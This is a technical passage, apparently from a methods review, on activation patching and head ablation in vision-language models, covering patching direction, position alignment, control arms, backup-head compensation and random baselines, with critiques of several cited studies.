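Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several text models by each measure. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on one task and 0.10 on another. Swapping a photograph changes activations at hundreds of positions, so the two rankings may well diverge in VLMs too. Editing a single object should keep them closer.

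The effects of single patches are also not additive. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

Automated searches can have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a greedy search that restores one component at a time, applied to a step that needs two inputs. Restoring the first input has no effect while the second is still corrupted, so the search leaves the first out of the circuit but keeps it restored. Restoring the second input then has an effect, so the search includes it in the circuit. The search order alone determines which input is included.

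*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses only the restoring direction, so a component that needs another visual component can look unimportant.

With two real photographs, the direction is partly a matter of naming, since patching "blue" into the yellow-banana run can be called either restoring "blue" or corrupting "yellow". Patching the other way can still give a different result, because a step that outputs "blue" if either of two heads carries "blue" will output "yellow" only if both carry "yellow". The researcher should therefore patch both ways and report both results.

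### Two studies of the same conflict

Both studies use Visual CounterFact, with its blue strawberries and blue bananas.

| | *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* | *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the runs | The picture | The question |
| Patched unit | The whole activation vector | The whole vector, one head's output or one MLP's output |
| Patched positions | All tokens, image tokens, text tokens or the last token | The last token |
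| Patched layers | One for each model | Every layer |
| Examples per model | 100 | 73 to 212 |

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* runs the model on a picture with an altered colour and copies in activations from the ordinary picture. It chooses the layer by applying the model's output layer to the last token at every depth and finding where the altered colour starts to score higher than the usual one. Patching only the last token near that layer left 90 to 98% of outputs unchanged and switched the answer to the usual colour in 0 to 1% of cases. Patching every token switched the answer to the usual colour in 60 to 84% of cases, and patching only the image tokens kept nearly all of this effect in most models.

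*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* asks models two questions, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" It uses only altered pictures for which the model answers the first question with the altered colour and the second with the usual colour. It then identifies heads that strongly shift the answer when patched at the last token. Each model has 8 to 24 "promoting heads", which push the answer towards the donor's. Zeroing all of them at the last token flipped 68 to 96% of answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers to the "this" question.

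The paper distinguishes between routing heads, which control where information comes from, and later writing heads, which directly promote the answer word. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected routing heads gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention under the "this" question. In PaliGemma, their attention barely changed, but what they read from the attended tokens did. When the researchers translated the change in a writing head's output into vocabulary scores, the altered colour was among the top 20 words in over 80% of examples.

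The researchers repeated the procedure on WHOOPS!, a set of images that defy common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Each model answered the two questions differently for 17 to 33 of the 42 items. A fresh search again found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads. Zeroing the heads from this search flipped 38 to 59% of the "usually" answers and 4 to 14% of the "this" answers. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. The exact rates are uncertain with so few items, but the recurrence of the same heads is good evidence that they do more than handle colour words.

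The paper also calls its heads sufficient to restore the usual-colour answer, but its patching results don't support that. Copying a head's activation from the "this" run into the "usually" run flipped 27 to 74% of answers, which is evidence that the usual-colour answer depends on the head. A test of sufficiency has to copy from the "usually" run into the "this" run, and patching single heads in that direction flipped at most 2.6% of answers.

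### Why the two studies point to different tokens

The contrast between the two runs explains part of the disagreement. If both runs use the same picture and it comes before the question, left-to-right attention makes the activations at the image tokens identical, so patching them has no effect. Changing only the question will therefore produce effects only at text positions, no matter how much the answer depends on the picture.

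*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) shows this within one task, asking VLMs about the relative position of objects in synthetic scenes. When the two runs differed in where the objects were, patching the image tokens recovered the most. When they differed in which object the question used as the reference, patching the words for the two objects worked best. In both cases, the last token carried the decision at late layers.

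The layer matters as well. The model predicts its next word from the last token, so replacing that token's activation after the final layer always produces the donor's answer. Last-token patching therefore fails only up to the layer where the relevant information reaches that token. In the three models for which it shows individual cases, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* patched about two layers before the average point where the altered colour takes the lead at the last token, so a weak effect there is unsurprising.

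A robustness check in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* supports this explanation. It kept the question fixed, changed the picture and still patched only the last token. Most of the recovery came in the second half of the network, as in the main experiment. So the last token does respond to an image contrast if it is patched at a late enough layer.

The layer can't explain everything, though. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying last-token activations from the "this" run into the "usually" run flipped half of the answers by layer 12. The first study's average crossover for that model is at layer 12.7, yet its last-token patches had almost no effect. The contrast probably matters more here.

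The same robustness check also qualifies the paper's main conclusion, that visual answers come by default and survive the loss of the heads. When the researchers zeroed the heads they had found by changing the picture, the flip rates were:

| Model | "Usually" answers flipped | "This" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
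| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The asymmetry reversed in three of the five models. The paper correctly emphasises that 40.6% is still below the 68 to 96% of the main experiment. But a search based on a change of question is weak evidence about how fragile visual answers are, because it finds heads that matter when the question asks for prior knowledge. A search based on a change of picture can find heads that matter for reading the picture.

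The patched unit differs too. A whole activation vector contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, while a single head contributes one term to it. If patching the vector at layer 20 has an effect, that doesn't mean a component in layer 20 produced the effect.

### Patching every position repeats the donor run

Let $H_\ell$ be the activations at all positions after layer $\ell$. In an ordinary insertion model, the next layer computes its output from these alone:

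$$H_{\ell+1}=F_{\ell+1}(H_\ell).$$

If the researcher replaces all of $H_\ell$ with the donor's activations, every later layer computes what it computed in the donor run, so the model gives the donor's answer. This happens at any layer, including layers that contribute nothing to the task, so the changed answer doesn't help locate the circuit.

The argument holds only if the two runs have the same length and position numbering and no picture information enters after the patched layer. It therefore fails for cross-attention models, and for Qwen3-VL if the patch comes before the last injection of encoder features. It also covers only the first generated word, because for later words the layers before the patch still use stored activations from the original run.

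*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* patched nine ordinary insertion models, using pairs of pictures that differ only in colour. The full-sequence flip rate of 60 to 84% should therefore equal the share of samples for which the model answers with the altered colour for the altered picture and the usual colour for the ordinary one. The paper treats the flips as causal evidence about the chosen layer, but patching any other layer should have given the same rate.

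It also treats the absence of reverse flips in 900 samples as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. A reverse flip would require the model to answer "yellow" for the blue banana and "blue" for the yellow one, which would be very odd whatever the layer does.

LLaVA-NeXT's results fit an exact repeat less neatly. The model flipped in 60 samples, which the paper gives as 82% of those where it had first answered with the altered colour, so there were about 73 such samples. If it had already answered the remaining 27 with the usual colour, most of those answers should have stayed the same, yet 96 of the 100 outputs changed. The measure of change may count differences in wording, or the patch may have missed something. Comparing each patched answer with the donor's own answer would show which. This check is worth doing in any study, since the two answers should always match.

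The partial patches are the informative ones. The table below lists the models in order of depth, which is how far through the network the altered colour overtakes the usual one on average. The middle columns show the number of flips in 100 samples.

| Model | Depth | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens | Share kept by image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
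| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| InternVL2 | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

The paper attributes the 70% in Qwen2-VL to its architecture and says that the difference disappears in larger models. Patching depth is a simpler explanation. The two models that kept clearly less than the full effect have the latest crossovers, and their larger versions cross over earlier. If the researchers patched those two later than the rest, more of the colour information would already have moved to text positions. Patching image tokens at several depths in each model would distinguish the two explanations.

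The Qwen2-VL row also contradicts the paper's claim that text tokens carry no causal information. Patching text tokens alone flipped no answers, but patching all tokens flipped 25 more answers than patching the image tokens alone. In those cases, patching the image tokens was not enough, and the other positions mattered once the image tokens were patched too. The same kind of interaction makes restoring and inserting give different results.

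### The order of the image and the question

When the image comes before the request, changing the request has no effect on activations at the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with requests padded to equal length. When they put the request first, the same changes to the request altered those activations by up to 155.7.

A circuit found with one order of image and question may not exist with the other. If the question comes first, image tokens can already select the object the question is about, and patching them transfers that selection along with the image content. If the image comes first, the selection has to happen at text positions. Only the last token of the prompt can depend on the whole image and the whole question, which is why Zhang and colleagues read their joint probes there.

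Some VLMs don't use left-to-right attention throughout. PaliGemma, one of the model families in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, lets image and prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions, so its image tokens can depend on the question whether the image comes before or after it.

For an insertion model with left-to-right attention and no later image injections, the architecture fixes several results in advance, provided that the lengths match:

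| Difference between the runs | Patched positions | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or question | All | Any | Donor's answer |
| Picture or question | Last token | After the final layer | Donor's answer |
| Picture only | Image tokens | Input to the language model | Donor's answer |
| Picture only | Text before the image | Any | No change |
| Question only, image first | Image tokens | Any | No change |

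When the picture is changed, the image tokens carry the full effect at the first layer and the last token carries it at the final layer, in every model. These two results are good tests of the patching code. In a layer-by-layer curve, only the layers where the effect moves, and any positions it passes through, are findings.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* traces how visual information moves among the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token. The direct route runs from the image tokens to the last token, while the text-mediated route passes through the question tokens first.

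When Qwen3-VL-4B was asked how two objects relate, patching had an effect at the image tokens in early layers, the question's tokens in middle layers and the last token in late layers. For object recognition with an open question, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For questions about an object's position, information went directly from the image tokens to the last token on simple drawings, but passed through the question's tokens on photographs. Patching three neighbouring layers together gave the same pattern, so the null results at the question's tokens probably aren't due to information being spread across adjacent layers.

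The researchers also blocked attention between groups of tokens at every layer. On photographs, accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

| Task | Last token can't attend to the image | Question can't attend to the image | Last token can't attend to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Position | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

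Patching had identified the direct route as the one in use, but blocking it didn't harm recognition. The paper attributes this to the model falling back on the question's tokens, as it does with noise images. Blocking attention, like using noise images, therefore tests which routes the model can do without, not which one it normally uses.

That explanation is plausible, but the groups exclude the markers around the image and the tokens of the chat template, which the researchers neither patched nor blocked. Some template tokens usually come between the question and the last token, so they could relay visual information. The paper raises this possibility to explain why relations lost only 1.5 points when the last token couldn't attend to the question. It applies equally to the "direct" route, since information could pass from the image to the last token through a template token.

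For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports that patching found much the same routes as in Qwen, including a direct route for recognition. But stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image reduced recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same score the model gets without an image. Stopping the last token from attending to the image reduced recognition by half a percentage point. Perhaps the last token depends on something computed at the question's tokens, or perhaps blocking attention at every layer disrupts the model in some other way. Either way, "direct" may be too strong a word for the recognition route in this model.

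Assigning every position, including the markers and template tokens, to a group would make the groups cover the whole sequence. Patching all the groups together would then have to reproduce the donor's answer.

### Aligning the positions

Two questions of equal length line up token by token, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* checks at run time that both inputs have the same shape.

When patching between two images, their token grids need the same dimensions, not just the same number of tokens. Models usually read image tokens row by row, so a token's position in the image depends on the width of the grid. Counting from zero, token 100 is in row 4, column 4 of a grid 24 tokens wide, but in row 3, column 10 of a grid 30 tokens wide. If the grids differ, a tool that copies tokens by index up to the end of the shorter sequence would run without an error but put parts of the picture in the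 wrong place. Resizing both images to identical dimensions prevents this.

Even aligned tokens carry position in two ways. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) explains that the vision encoder gives each patch a position code, and that the language model then assigns its own position numbers to the tokens. Copying an image token's activation transfers the position information stored by the encoder, but the language model still applies the position number of the slot that receives it. The paper notes that earlier patching experiments with mirrored or rearranged images did not test these position codes. Such experiments can show that image tokens carry left-right information, but not which of the two codes the model uses.

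Patching only part of an image is harder when an object moves between the two images. In a mirrored photograph, for example, copying the tokens at the dog's old position brings in whatever is there now. *Who Is Left of Whom?* includes patches that cover the boxes around both objects in the question. If the objects are about the same size and swap places, the two boxes together cover about the same area in both images. For a colour edit, the object's own box is enough. The encoder can still spread information about the object to tokens outside the box, so a small effect from patching the box doesn't prove that the model ignores the object.

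### States the model never produces

A partial patch leaves the model in a state that no single input would normally produce. For example, patching the image tokens in the middle of the network gives them activations from one picture, while the text tokens already contain information from another.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that interventions commonly push activations outside their natural range, and proves that this must happen eventually when researchers patch individual coordinates. In a simple version, natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, which contains the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its natural range.

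Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with such a state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a dispute about patches that change only one direction of an activation. One group showed that these patches can produce the right answer through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and another questioned how often that happens. A successful patch can therefore also be misleading if it works through such a pathway.

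In VLMs, the danger seems to depend heavily on the second image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, patches between two drawings mostly produced one of the two expected answers. With a noise image in the receiving run, patching on the position task almost always produced the wrong answer "center". The share of patched answers that match neither run is therefore worth reporting alongside the flip rate.

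Some tools are designed to detect unnatural states directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text responses, fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations. It flags a patched activation if its distance from the mean, scaled by how much the activations vary in each direction, exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and pernicious otherwise.

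Neither threshold would work well for circuit validation. In many dimensions, even ordinary activations lie far from the mean. With 100 independent dimensions, the typical distance is about 10. A cutoff based on ordinary activations that weren't used to fit the distribution would be safer. Effect size can't separate a harmful patch from a successful one, because a component that carries the answer will also have a large effect.

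A donor with the same answer is a more direct check. If the image in the receiving run shows a red ball, the researcher can copy activations from another picture of a red ball, at the same positions and layer as in the main experiment. The colour information is then the same, so a large drop in the score for "red" must come from other differences between the pictures or from the hybrid state. If the same patch from a blue ball has a much larger effect, the difference between the two effects is better evidence about colour than the blue ball's effect alone.

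## Ablating the circuit on matched and mismatched pairs

A researcher can separate lost image evidence from generic damage by ablating the same components on a matched pair and a mismatched pair. The mismatched image contains no evidence for the right answer, so any drop in performance on that pair should come from generic damage alone. Subtracting that drop from the drop on the matched pair should leave the part caused by lost evidence.

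Kadir and Sonntag use this difference as their necessity score:

$$\text{score} = \big(P_{\text{matched}} - P_{\text{matched}}^{\text{masked}}\big) - \big(P_{\text{mismatched}} - P_{\text{mismatched}}^{\text{masked}}\big).$$

They asked Qwen3-VL-8B 400 questions of the form "Which of the following is shown in this image?", each with four ImageNet classes as options in random order. $P$ is the probability of the correct letter, relative to the other three. For the mismatched arm, they kept the question and showed a photograph of a class that wasn't among the options. The mask stops 100 heads, about 9% of the total, from attending to any image token, while all other heads still can.

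They tested 12 sets of heads, each chosen for how strongly its heads attend to the relevant part of an image. The strongest set came from COCO photographs and requests such as "Find the truck.", with attention measured from the words of the request. Its results were:

| | Unmasked | Masked | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.995 | 0.883 | 0.112 | 0.088 to 0.136 |
| Mismatched | 0.217 | 0.230 | −0.013 | −0.045 to 0.020 |
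| Score | | | 0.125 | 0.086 to 0.163 |

The mismatched arm could hardly have dropped, so the contrast between a clear drop in the matched arm and none in the mismatched arm is less clean than it looks.

### The mismatched arm starts at chance

Guessing among four randomly ordered options gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy on the mismatched pairs is already about 25% without a mask, so it would stay near that level even if a mask destroyed the model.

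A simple model of generic damage shows how much this matters. Suppose the masked heads carry no image evidence, but masking them makes the model guess at random on a share $d$ of all questions. The two drops are then

$$d\,(0.995-0.25)=0.745\,d \quad\text{and}\quad d\,(0.217-0.25)=-0.033\,d.$$

With $d = 0.15$, the matched drop is 0.112, equal to the measured value, and the mismatched drop is −0.005, well inside the measured interval. So these two arms can't distinguish heads that carry evidence from heads whose removal breaks the model on 15% of questions. A mask that destroyed the model completely would score about 0.78, far higher than any of the 12 sets.

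The mismatched drop was within 0.013 of zero for every set, and its interval always included zero. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge that their score is therefore the matched drop plus noise. Subtracting the mismatched arm made the intervals 1.5 to 7 times as wide. Nine of the 12 sets had a matched drop whose interval was above zero, but for four of them the interval was no longer above zero after the subtraction. For one of those four, the estimate hardly changed, from 0.032 to 0.030, but the interval widened from (0.017, 0.048) to (−0.001, 0.059). For the strongest set, a tenth of the score comes from a small rise in the mismatched arm. The matched drop of 0.112 is the better estimate, and readers can see this when both arms are reported.

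The mismatched average also obscures large changes on individual questions. Without a mask, the letter counted as correct had a probability below 0.05 on 62% of the mismatched questions and above 0.5 on 20%. For the sets chosen by attention from question or answer tokens, masking changed this probability by 0.14 to 0.21 on a typical question, but the increases and decreases cancelled out in the average. The model was probably picking whichever option most resembled the photograph. If so, some of these changes reflect lost image evidence, and testing with mismatched photographs wouldn't measure damage alone even if the average started high enough to fall.

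### A control question that the text answers

Kadir and Sonntag wanted control performance to start high enough that it could fall, so they replaced the mismatched pair with a multiple-choice question that the model can answer from the text, shown next to an irrelevant photograph. The answer should be affected if the ablation damages the model generally, but not if it only removes image evidence.

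They also tested five sets of heads chosen to cause generic damage. The first contained the heads that attend most to the first token of the prompt, which often attracts attention without carrying relevant content (an "attention sink"). The second contained the heads that attend most to text, and the third contained all the heads in three neighbouring layers. The last two were large random sets.

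| Masked heads | Number | Matched drop | Score with mismatched arm | Score with text-solvable arm | Text-solvable drop with text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest discovered set | 100 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.645 |
| Attention sinks | 100 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Text-heavy heads | 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.415 |
| Three whole layers | 96 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.232 |
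| Random | 200 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.718 |
| Random | 400 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.776 |

Stopping the discovered heads from attending to the image lowered the probability on the text-solvable question by less than 0.00001. On its own, that result could come from another condition in which the probability never changes. But the probability fell by 0.645 when the researchers stopped the same heads from attending to the text (last column), so it can change in this condition.

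This control rules out the simple damage model. One of the drops in the last column is 0.776, so the unmasked probability was at least that high. Random guessing on 15% of questions would then have lowered that probability by at least $0.15 \times (0.776-0.25) \approx 0.08$, thousands of times the measured change. The text-solvable score equals the matched drop, but here the subtraction could have reduced it. Milder damage might still go unnoticed if the model was almost certain of its answers, so the text question should be about as hard for the model as the image question.

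The five damage sets are weaker evidence than they seem. Their low scores are meant to show that generic damage doesn't raise the score, but hiding the image from these heads did almost no damage. The matched drops were at most 0.010, so the control arm had almost nothing to subtract. The sets caused damage only under a different intervention, hiding the text from the heads, and even then the attention sinks had little effect. The results do show that hiding the image from as many as 400 heads lowers performance by about one percentage point, so this kind of mask isn't harmful in itself. A direct test of the score would need an intervention that lowers the matched arm by around 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the image, such as hiding the question from some heads. A good control arm should then bring the score back to about zero.

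A text-solvable arm can also hide a real visual circuit, because some heads do the same job for text and images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) studies heads that locate relevant items in long inputs. Masking the top 5% of these heads caused severe failures in retrieving both text and images. If the control question had required retrieval from text, subtracting the control's drop would have cancelled much of the effect on images. A drop in this arm is therefore ambiguous, but no drop is good evidence against generic damage. The model's outputs can help explain a drop. With the top 10% masked, the model often repeated the same phrase or characters until it ran out of tokens, an obvious sign of damage.

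Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, use a similar check of the output. They asked VLMs to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Masking the 20 heads that attend most to the right region lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The masked models still wrote valid boxes, but in the wrong places. Masking therefore probably didn't break the models completely, though writing four plausible numbers is much easier than writing the right ones. A text-solvable version could state the coordinates in the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. If masking the same heads didn't lower accuracy there, the heads would be needed for finding the object and not for writing coordinates.

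### Hiding the target or another part of the image

Another repair keeps the image and the question the same in both arms and changes only what the heads can't see. Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and asked which of four classes was shown. Only the target photograph matched an option. They hid one cell of the grid from the chosen heads, either the target or another cell of the same size, and computed

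$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{other cell hidden}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{target cell hidden}).$$

Without any mask, the model was right 98% of the time, so accuracy could fall in both arms. Graying out the target cell in the image reduced accuracy to 25%, while graying out another cell gave 99%. The difference in probability between the two kinds of graying was 0.716, which is the largest effect that masking heads could be expected to produce.

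Masking the strongest set from the main experiment gave a contrast of 0.333, or 47% of the attainable effect. The corresponding set found with comic strips instead of photographs gave 0.381, or 53%. These results come from only 120 grids, but they are hard to explain by generic damage. If hiding either cell makes the model answer at random on the same share $d$ of questions, the contrast is multiplied by $1-d$, so this kind of damage can't create a contrast where there was none.

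The region contrast also revealed effects that did not show up in the original score. One set had a matched-minus-mismatched score of 0.010 (interval −0.019 to 0.038) but a region contrast of 0.181 (interval 0.117 to 0.244). The two measures also use different tasks, so the better control may not account for the whole change. A small photograph among three others may be harder to recognise with only the remaining heads than one that fills the image.

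Heads that only relay all four photographs, regardless of the question, would produce the same result. To test whether the heads use the question to select a cell, the researcher can ask two questions about different cells of the same grid, hide each cell in turn, and compute the interaction contrast.

### Both arms need room to move

The difference between two drops is informative only if generic damage could have lowered both arms. The researcher should therefore check the unmasked performance of each arm before ablating anything. Kadir and Sonntag did this for eight benchmarks that they had converted to the matched and mismatched format, each with four options:

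| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.753 |
| CountBenchQA | 0.897 | 0.220 | 0.677 |
| MMStar | 0.935 | 0.367 | 0.568 |
| VAW | 0.780 | 0.468 | 0.312 |
| Spatial457 | 0.735 | 0.527 | 0.208 |
| MathVista | 0.870 | 0.730 | 0.140 |
| CV-Bench | 0.740 | 0.605 | 0.135 |
| SpatialRGPT | 0.492 | 0.470 | 0.022 |

In the last five rows, the mismatched arm scores high enough for ablation to lower its score, but only because the model can often answer correctly without the right image. On CV-Bench, the answer is "1" for about 80% of items, and on Spatial457 it is "False" for 53%. Removing the image evidence could therefore lower the matched arm's score by at most roughly the difference between the arms. On SpatialRGPT that difference is 0.022, so ablating even a circuit that carried all of the visual evidence would appear to have almost no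 effect. Correcting for the model's preferred answers brought four of the five mismatched arms close to chance, which removes the shortcut but leaves scores that ablation can barely lower.

Ablation can also reduce an arm's accuracy to its minimum. In one test in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, masking reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both text and images. When both accuracies fall to zero, the difference between the two drops equals the difference between the unmasked accuracies, regardless of what the heads do. Masking fewer heads would keep accuracy above zero, so the drops could be compared.

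The ablation experiment in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* avoids floor effects by keeping only pictures for which both arms start at 100% accuracy. A general breakdown is therefore unlikely to explain why zeroing the heads flipped far more "usually" answers than "this" answers. However, the right answer could have a larger logit lead in the "this" arm, in which case the same disturbance would flip fewer answers there. The logit differences should therefore be reported alongside the flip rates.

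Log-odds would also help with the matched arm of the ImageNet experiment. A probability of 0.995 corresponds to log-odds of 5.3. Halving the log-odds lowers the probability only to 0.934, so ablating a set of heads that supplied half of the evidence would lower the probability by just 0.06.

### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make a real circuit look unnecessary, because other components may compensate for its removal. Researchers first studied this in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text.

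Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* how large the error can be. In GPT-2 small, three heads help choose the right name at the end of a sentence. Ablating all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Ablating all 11 together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

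The clearest evidence in VLMs comes from Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*. They tested whether LLaVA models recognise parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. At each layer of the language model, they translated the activations at the part's image tokens into vocabulary scores and checked how highly the right word ranked. They then blocked those tokens from receiving information from the rest of the image, in the vision encoder, in the language model or in both.

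Blocking attention in the language model alone made little difference. Blocking it in the encoder alone did some harm, but the language model largely recovered the information. Blocking it in both made recognition collapse, so testing only one at a time would have underestimated the role of each. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers had almost no visible effect, and recovery was weaker in the smaller models. As more encoder layers were blocked, the right word also emerged later in the language model, which suggests that the later layers were doing extra processing. These tests measured only what the image tokens contain, so they don't show how much the model's final answers would have changed.

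In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the image from one head at a time. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They suggest that other heads may compensate for the blocked one, but a small effect could also mean that many heads each contribute a little.

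Their next experiment helps distinguish the two. They blocked many random groups of heads and used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. They then counted how many top-ranked heads were needed to raise faithfulness above 0.8 and to lower completeness (the score without those heads) below 0.2. The completeness threshold required many more heads, and the gap grew with model size. If contributions added up, the two scores would sum to 1 and the same number of heads would meet both thresholds, so the remaining heads could supply part of what the top heads supplied. This shows redundancy, but not necessarily that any head changes its behaviour after an ablation.

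*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that zeroing all 21 promoting heads in Qwen-VL 7B flipped many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, zeroing any one head alone was not enough. The corresponding figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%. The paper describes such cases as compensated, but they would also occur if the heads' effects simply added together. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and each of 21 heads contributes half a point. Removing one head leaves a lead of 4.5, while removing all of them reverses the answer, even though no other component has compensated. Single ablations did lower the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points in these models, an effect that flip rates don't show.

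The same uncertainty affects the necessity score. Kadir and Sonntag found groups of 71 to 91 heads that scored 0.029 to 0.036 above random sets, but random subsets of 9 to 29 of these heads averaged about zero. The other heads may have compensated, or the loss may have been too small to show when probabilities start at 0.995. A small circuit with a score of zero could therefore still be real, so researchers should repeat the test with larger sets.

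The model can also compensate by using what it knows about language. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), after a VLM's main vision heads were ablated, it more often gave answers that sounded plausible but didn't fit the picture, such as a common kind of object instead of the specific one shown. If the most common answer is right, accuracy stays high even though the visual circuit is gone. The matched pairs should therefore include many pictures for which the most likely answer from the text alone is wrong.

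Gong and colleagues look for components that compensate for an ablated circuit by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the circuit intact and once with it already ablated. Ablating a backup head has little effect in the first case and a larger one in the second, so they rank heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so damage alone doesn't explain the ranking.

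They also removed the three original heads while holding the other heads they had identified at their normal outputs, so those could not compensate. The right name's lead then fell sharply. Researchers could run the same procedure in a VLM on matched pairs and on text-solvable questions. A head whose importance grows only on the matched pairs is probably a backup for the visual evidence, while one whose importance grows on both may be responding to a more general disturbance.

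## Comparing the circuit with random components and untrained models

If masking a circuit of 100 attention heads lowers accuracy by ten points, that drop means little without a comparison to masking 100 other heads. A random baseline repeats the intervention on components that no discovery method selected, and measures how often an arbitrary set of the same kind scores as high as the circuit. How often this happens depends on the criteria for "the same kind".

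### What the random sets have to match

The random set must have the same number of components as the circuit because larger sets usually have larger effects. In Kadir and Sonntag's two strongest rankings of heads, the necessity score was 0.015 to 0.045 when they masked the top 20 to 60 heads, and 0.09 to 0.20 when they masked the top 100 to 160.

The random heads have to come from the same layers as the circuit because heads at different depths have different functions. Once the relevant image information has moved to text positions, hiding the image from later heads changes little. A circuit from the middle layers could therefore have a larger effect than heads drawn from the whole model just because of its depth.

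Attention to the image matters too, since masking the image has no effect on a head that ignores it. The 12 sets of heads that Kadir and Sonntag tested gave 17 to 24% of their attention to image tokens on average, while random sets from the same layers gave about 4 to 6%. A comparison matched only by layer could therefore show merely that heads that attend to the image matter more than heads that don't.

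Kadir and Sonntag addressed this with a second kind of random set, matched on both layer and attention to the image. Every set that had beaten its layer-matched random sets on necessity also beat these. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image gave a necessity score of −0.002, so attending to the image is evidently not enough to make a head necessary.

However, they measured this attention at the last token of the prompt, while the necessity effect arises at the question and option tokens. The score was 0.140 when they hid the image from their strongest set only at the question and option tokens, and zero when they hid it only at the last token. Heads that attend strongly to any part of the image from the question tokens might therefore be as necessary as the discovered ones. Comparing the discovered heads with random sets matched on attention from those tokens would test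 this.

### Drawing the sets and ranking the circuit

For a circuit made of attention heads, the procedure is:

1. Count the circuit's heads in each layer.
2. Measure how much of each head's attention goes to image tokens, on prompts unrelated to the test, and sort the heads into five equal groups.
3. Replace each head in the circuit with a random head from the same layer and attention group. Exclude the circuit's own heads and don't use any head twice. If no head is left in the group, use the nearest group in that layer.
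4. Apply the same intervention to the random set, on the same test items, and compute the same score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $R$ random sets.
6. Count the random sets that score at least as high as the circuit, and call this number $b$.

The rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

The added 1s count the circuit itself as one of the $R+1$ sets. If the circuit were another random set, each rank would be equally likely, so it would rank first with probability $1/(R+1)$. Step 3 fails if the circuit contains more than half of a layer's heads. For example, if 20 of a layer's 32 heads are in the circuit, only 12 remain to replace them.

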